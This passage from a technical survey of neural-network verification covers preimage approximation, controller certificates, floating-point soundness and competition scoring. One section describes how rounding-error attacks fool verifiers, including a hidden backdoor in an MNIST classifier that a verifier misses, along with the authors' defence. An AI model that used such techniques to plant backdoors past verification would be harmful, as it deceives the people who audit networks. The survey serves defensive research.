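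Another approach is to design the predictor so that its preimages are simple. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) predict a score as the smallest of Q functions, each increasing with distance from its own centre. The distance can weight some directions more than others. The score is at most a threshold g exactly when at least one of the functions is, so the inputs that score at most g form a union of at most Q ellipsoids.

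This describes the learned predictor exactly, though not necessarily the system it models, and it cannot be applied to an existing ReLU classifier. Hess and Feuerriegel prove that their predictors can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set, but the theorem does not bound how large Q must be.

### Preimages with a small permitted error

Marzari and colleagues give up certainty to get fewer pieces and shorter running times. Their method, RF-ProVe, replaces linear bounds with samples and decision trees:

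1. Draw 20,000 inputs from the allowed box and run the network on each.
2. Train many shallow decision trees to separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones. Every leaf of a tree corresponds to a box in the input space.
3. Keep the boxes that contain only safe samples.
4. If a box contains fewer than n samples, draw n new ones inside it and discard the box if any of them is unsafe.
5. Stop when the remaining boxes reach the target coverage, estimated from new samples.

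If the safe share of a box is below R, the probability that n independent samples are all safe is less than Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ gives n = ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues use R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, so n is about 1,380. For a fixed box, if all n samples are safe, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of its volume is unsafe. The box may therefore still contain counterexamples, and the test does not limit how close they can be to a given input.

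The confidence level also applies to each box separately. Among 1,000 candidate boxes that all exceed the permitted error, up to one should pass on average. Extending the 99.9% confidence to all 1,000 would take about twice as many samples per box. Boxes that already hold n training samples skip the new test, but the tree chose their edges using those same samples, so the calculation does not strictly apply to them. Overlapping boxes can also each stay within 0.5% error while their union exceeds it, because they may share most of their safe volume but contain different unsafe parts.

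Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on coverage, but their experiments don't come close to meeting its conditions. The theorem assumes that the preimage is a union of boxes with sides above a minimum length. At the tree depth they used, it would also require more than 1.4 billion training samples for a task with four inputs. The coverage figures below are therefore estimates, each from 10,000 samples. Dubinsrejoin is a flight-control task with a larger network than the others.

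| Task | Pieces, PREMAP | Pieces, RF-ProVe | Coverage, PREMAP | Coverage, RF-ProVe | Time, PREMAP | Time, RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15 | 15 | 90.8% | 90.5% | 12.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66 | 22 | 75.5% | 76.8% | 32 s | 4.5 s |
| Lunarlander | 97 | 42 | 75.1% | 75.6% | 85 s | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002 | 136 | 78.7% | 90.1% | 656 s | 66 s |

The measured error was 0.06% on VCAS and 0.3% on the other tasks, within the permitted 0.5%. Without the test in step 4, the error rose to about 3.5% on Lunarlander and Dubinsrejoin. On artificial problems with up to 30 inputs and a permitted error of 5%, coverage stayed above 75%. Marzari and colleagues did not test images, arguing that boxes of pixel values are hard to interpret.

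### Inner sets for feedback systems

When a neural network controls a vehicle, each action changes the network's next input. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) look for a box of states that are certain to lead to a goal, whatever disturbances occur within given limits. They call this box an inner set.

They start from a larger box that contains all the states they are looking for. For any smaller candidate box, they compute a set that contains every state the system could reach from it. If even this enlarged set lies within the goal, the candidate is certified. They propose three ways to find a candidate:

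- SHARP shrinks the larger box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate, and repeats the reachability check many times.
- CRISP samples states, keeps those that lead to the goal, and fits the largest box it can inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that fail. This requires integer variables, because the box can exclude each failing sample along any of the coordinates.

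The next table gives the volume of the certified box and the running time for five steps, using the smallest controller for each system. TORA is a cart with an actuator, Unicycle is a simple car, and Attitude is a rotating aircraft.

| System | State variables | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 0.000019 in 7 s | 0.00038 in 9 s | 0.0000024 in 7 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 0.0059 in 158 s | 0.019 in 137 s | 0.017 in 50 s |
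| Attitude | 6 | 0.00013 in 18,041 s | 0.00069 in 5,297 s | 0.00041 in 13,828 s |

These volumes do not show how much of the true set is covered, because the true set's volume is unknown. An earlier tool, BURNS, found a larger set for TORA but did not check it with a reachability computation, and it found no usable set for the other two systems. A single box avoids a growing list of pieces but may leave out much of an irregular set. Akinwande and colleagues say their methods still perform worse as the number of state variables grows.

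The full FABRIC strategy computes an outer approximation of the states reachable from the start and an inner approximation of the states that lead to the goal. If the outer approximation fits inside the inner one, the system is certain to reach the goal. With the largest Unicycle controller, this took 385 seconds, compared with 2,928 for forward analysis alone. On TORA and Attitude, proving that the system reaches its goal took longer this way than with forward analysis alone.

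### Safety certificates for controllers

A controller may have to keep a system safe indefinitely, as well as reach a goal in a fixed number of steps. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a second network, V, to mark the states from which the system will stay safe. Wherever V(x) ≤ 0, the state x must satisfy the safety constraint, and V must also be at most 0 at the next state. A system that starts in this region then never leaves it, so the region is an inner approximation of the safe states.

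Training requires finding states that violate these conditions and correcting V there. An earlier method by Yang and colleagues searches for these states with PGD, which can miss whole groups of violations. Clement and colleagues instead use decision trees, as RF-ProVe does, to enclose the violations in boxes, and then sample training examples from the boxes. Some states in the boxes may satisfy both conditions, so the method checks each sampled state before using it. The boxes only guide training, and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues provides the proof by checking both conditions over the whole state space.

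Coverage here is the share of safe states that lie inside the certified region, where a state counts as safe if a simulation of 100 steps from it breaks no constraint. The figures are averages over three runs:

| System | State variables | Coverage, PGD | Coverage, boxes | Time, PGD | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
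| RoboRacer | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 s | 1,729 s |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The boxes shortened training on every system, but clearly enlarged the certified region only on Robot Arm and RoboRacer, a small racing car. On Cart Pole, the violations have curved boundaries, which boxes approximate poorly.

A certificate can also act as a shield while the system runs. If the main controller's next action would take the system out of the certified region, a backup controller takes over. The proof covers the backup controller and a ReLU network that approximates the system's dynamics, so the guarantee requires that approximation to be exact inside the certified region. In five simulated RoboRacer runs with disturbances and a 0.11-second steering delay, the shielded car never collided. The car collided in all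 five runs with the main controller alone and in four with the backup controller alone. The shielded car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified region, so the certificate may not account for all the improvement.

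## Whether proofs and counterexamples hold for the running network (2021–2026)

The proofs described so far concern an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, but the network people run rounds almost every result. The verifier also rounds, and its code may contain bugs. Running the network once is enough to check whether a counterexample is real, but there is no such test for a proof. A branch-and-bound proof may depend on hundreds of thousands of separate bounds, and the verifier can miss a counterexample if just one of them is slightly too high.

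### How rounding changes an answer

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in single precision and 53 in double precision. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows as the numbers get larger. In single precision, it is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ between 2 and 4, and about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ between 8 and 16.

In the running example, let x be the largest single-precision number below 3, about 2.99999976. The exact margin is 3 − x, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so the label is right. But a computer that follows the network's definition first computes x + 10 and rounds it to 13, the nearest number it can store. It then subtracts this from 13 and gets a margin of 0, which is a wrong answer. The statement that every input from 0 to x gets the right label is therefore true of the exact network but false of the running one.

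A verifier can easily miss the difference. Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verifiers typically save time by merging ReLUs that are always on into the next layer. Here the verifier would compute 3 − x directly, which single precision does without error.

With large numbers, the rounding error can be as large as the answer. For example, if ω = 2⁵⁴, then ω + 1 rounds to ω in double precision. Evaluated from left to right, ω + 1 − ω therefore gives 0, while ω − ω + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

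### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard attacked the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues without altering the networks, which they had trained on PGD attacks. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove robustness within ε.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed input whose margin is close to the lowest possible, and so barely above zero.
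3. Change small patches of that input at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the computed margin. Stop when rounding errors make it negative.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five ways of computing a convolution, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found a counterexample that the verifier had ruled out. In 18 of those, the input from step 2 was already misclassified, so they didn't need step 3. They found counterexamples in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, compared with 8 of 64 with matrix multiplication on a graphics processor.

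Few ordinary images would be as close to the edge of provable robustness as these were. For a typical network, rounding probably changes the true ρ very little. Loose bounds also give some protection: CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. That protection does not hold when the attacker designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified as robust, and found counterexamples in all five implementations.

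*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) turned the sum with ω into a switch, using a neuron that adds ω, −ω and 1. The running network adds the 1 last, so the neuron can output 1. The solvers behind the mixed-integer verifier handle the sum differently and lose the 1, so the verifier treats the switch as permanently off. It gave the wrong verdict for all 8,500 combinations of settings with each of three solvers.

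An attacker can hide a suspiciously large weight such as 2⁵⁴ by spreading it over many layers. With 20 layers, a typical weight is only about 6.5. This version still fooled the verifier in more than 90% of cases with ω = 2⁵⁴, and in all cases with larger values of ω.

Zombori and colleagues then added the switch to Wong and Kolter's MNIST network as a backdoor. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. At ε = 0.1, the verifier reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because raising that one pixel to slightly more than 0.05 triggers the backdoor on any image.

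Zombori and colleagues defend against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This doesn't change the network's accuracy, but ω and −ω no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1. About half the time, the change permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the verifier can detect it, and in one such network it found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. They suggest approving the altered network instead of the original, so that the approval is valid in both cases. They expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

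Even a verifier that uses exact arithmetic could not guarantee how the running network behaves, because its proof would be about a different computation from the one the hardware performs. It would correctly find that ω − ω + 1 equals 1, but a machine that adds the numbers in another order gets 0 if ω is so large that the 1 is lost to rounding. An attacker could therefore design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but misbehaves on particular hardware.

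### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Bugs in a verifier can also produce false proofs. If a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may be right, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance.

They drew random inputs with random labels and, for half of the inputs, picked a point near a corner of the allowed box. They then trained the network toward two conflicting goals, which were to misclassify each chosen point by a margin of at most about 0.01 and to correctly classify every nearby point that PGD found. Training on new PGD points kept undoing what the network had learned from earlier ones, so each training step used the points from the last 300 rounds.

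Zhou and colleagues then discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Of 260 planted in 26 networks, 206 survived. They measured two networks and found a correctly classified point within an average of 0.0003 of the counterexample on one and 0.0007 on the other, so the regions with wrong answers are very thin. They planted no counterexamples for the other half of the inputs, so that developers can't assume that every property is false.

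Any proof for one of the 206 is an error. Three verifiers made such errors, on five of the networks. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the table gives the result with neuron splitting, followed in brackets by the result with input splitting where it differs.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs, α,β-CROWN | False proofs, NeuralSAT | False proofs, Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
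| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 (6) | 9 (3) | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they use the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values by its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and silently gave wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

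The shared bug makes agreement among verifiers less reassuring, because two tools that compute their bounds with the same code can make the same mistake. No verifier reported a false proof on the 16 networks that had only ReLUs and ordinary layers. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the tools had only 100 seconds per property, and a tool that runs out of time can't give a wrong answer.

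### Networks whose answers are known in advance

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark, part of the annual competition, also tests for the opposite error, in which a verifier reports a violation of a property that holds. It consists of 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, half of which have a solution. As in the hardness proof of Katz and colleagues, each problem is encoded as a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the problem has a solution. A second output is positive whenever an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a counterexample must keep this output at or below 0, which closes the gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the original proof.

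In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly. CORA gave 99 right answers and one wrong, while the baseline SuperSimple gave 65 right and 14 wrong. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers based scoring on the counterexamples that the tools submitted and have not yet used answers known in advance.

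### When does a counterexample count?

If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers test the counterexample. If it is valid, the proof is wrong. In earlier years, to allow for rounding, they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. But a tolerance enlarges the feasible set, just as a relaxation does, so it can admit a counterexample even when the original set is empty.

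In the running example with ε = 2.49996, the lowest margin is 0.00008, so the network is robust. If inputs may exceed the limit by 0.0001, x = −2.50006 is allowed, and its margin is −0.00012. One tool could therefore correctly report a proof of the original property while another correctly submits this input as a counterexample to the enlarged one.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on each submitted input with fixed software on an ordinary processor and put the result in one of three categories:

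- If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof is penalised.
- If they do so only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used against anyone else's proof.
- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

In the example, x = −2.50006 now counts as incorrect, while x = −2.49996, with a margin of 0.00008, falls into the middle category. Two tools can still both earn points for opposite answers, but the tool with the correct proof no longer risks a penalty because of an input like the second one.

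The organisers acknowledge that the rules don't remove the underlying difficulty. Their reference run is also a floating-point computation. If it computed the running example in single precision, x ≈ 2.99999976 would pass as a counterexample, and a correct proof about the exact network would count as an error.

### What the error counts mix together

With a penalty of 150 points against 10 for a correct answer, answering pays off only if the tool is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers published these counts for the main track under the heading of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

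| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks with most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | SafeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), collision avoidance (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

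The error counts combine false proofs, which are the dangerous kind of error, with invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The SafeNLP results fit this explanation, since Agate had 661 errors and no accepted counterexamples there, while the best tools found 662. Most of Agate's verdicts on SafeNLP were probably right but lacked usable counterexamples.

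That can't explain all of Agate's errors. On the power-grid benchmark, Agate had 15 errors in 69 tasks, and α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the properties. At least eight of Agate's errors therefore concern properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are right, Agate reported violations that don't exist. For most of the other tools, including α,β-CROWN with its single error, the totals don't show whether an error was a false proof or a bad counterexample.

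The counts also leave out every false proof that no other tool refuted. This could matter for SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches for the largest and smallest outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. These verdicts are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs in 2026, with only two errors counted. The credited proofs include the one task on the image-generation benchmark that α,β-CROWN could not settle.

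ACT's result on the vision-transformer benchmark is harder to judge. ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks and won the benchmark, although α,β-CROWN proved only 123 and ACT came tenth overall. No tool found a counterexample on this benchmark, so the competition results can't show whether ACT's proofs are all correct. In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for every task on a vision-transformer benchmark, but Zhou and colleagues recount that those proofs later turned out to be unsound.

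### Making the arithmetic safe

A verifier can guard against its own rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the single-precision example, it would round x + 10 up to 13, get a lower bound of 0 on the margin and report no proof, which is the right outcome for the running network. According to Jia and Rinard, some bound-propagation verifiers, including DeepPoly, work this way. PyRAT's developers say their tool is also safe against rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

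The bounds become slightly looser, and they cover the running network only if the verifier accounts for how that network performs arithmetic. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware either invalidates the guarantee or requires a new analysis. If a machine may add numbers in any order, the bounds must hold for every order.

A verifier that computed with exact fractions would make no rounding errors. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough for neural networks, though they did not measure this. The bounds l and u would also have to be exact, and the proof would apply only to a network that computes exactly. They knew of no deep-learning library that supported exact computation.

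They also suggest changing the network so that rounding errors can't affect it. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the computer's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. The verifier and the running network then match exactly. However, this makes the network coarser, and researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

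### Proofs that another program can check

None of these measures helps against bugs in the verifier. One test that takes little compute is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies between its computed bounds. This can expose a bug but can't show that there are none. ACT includes a check of this kind.

A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof, so that a separate and much simpler program can check it. For the running example at ε = 2.4, with a₂ and a₃ as the outputs of ReLU(−x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 2), the whole proof is short:

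- If ReLU(−x − 1) is off, then a₂ = 0 and m = 3 − x + a₃. Since a₃ ≥ 0 and x ≤ 2.4, the margin is at least 0.6.
- If it is on, then a₂ = −x − 1 and m = 7 + 3x + a₃. Since a₃ ≥ −x − 2, the margin is at least 5 + 2x, and since x ≥ −2.4, that is at least 0.2.

The checker only needs to know which neuron to split and how many times to add each inequality. Because it doesn't repeat the search, it doesn't need an LP solver and can use exact fractions. The checker must also be free of bugs, but a short program is easier to inspect or prove correct than a large verifier that runs on graphics processors.

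The main drawback is the length of the proof. Each case needs its own list of multipliers, and in a deep network the bounds l and u on each unstable neuron need their own lists too. Branch and bound can need hundreds of thousands of cases, and the hardness results suggest that some robust networks have no short proof.

In 2022, Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces checkable proofs, but Zhou and colleagues note that such methods are tied to one particular verifier and can't test others. The organisers of the 2026 competition have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. This requirement would catch unsupported verdicts like SobolBox's even when nobody finds a counterexample. It would not protect against the switch that Zombori and colleagues described unless the proof also covered how the running network rounds numbers and the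 order in which it adds them.
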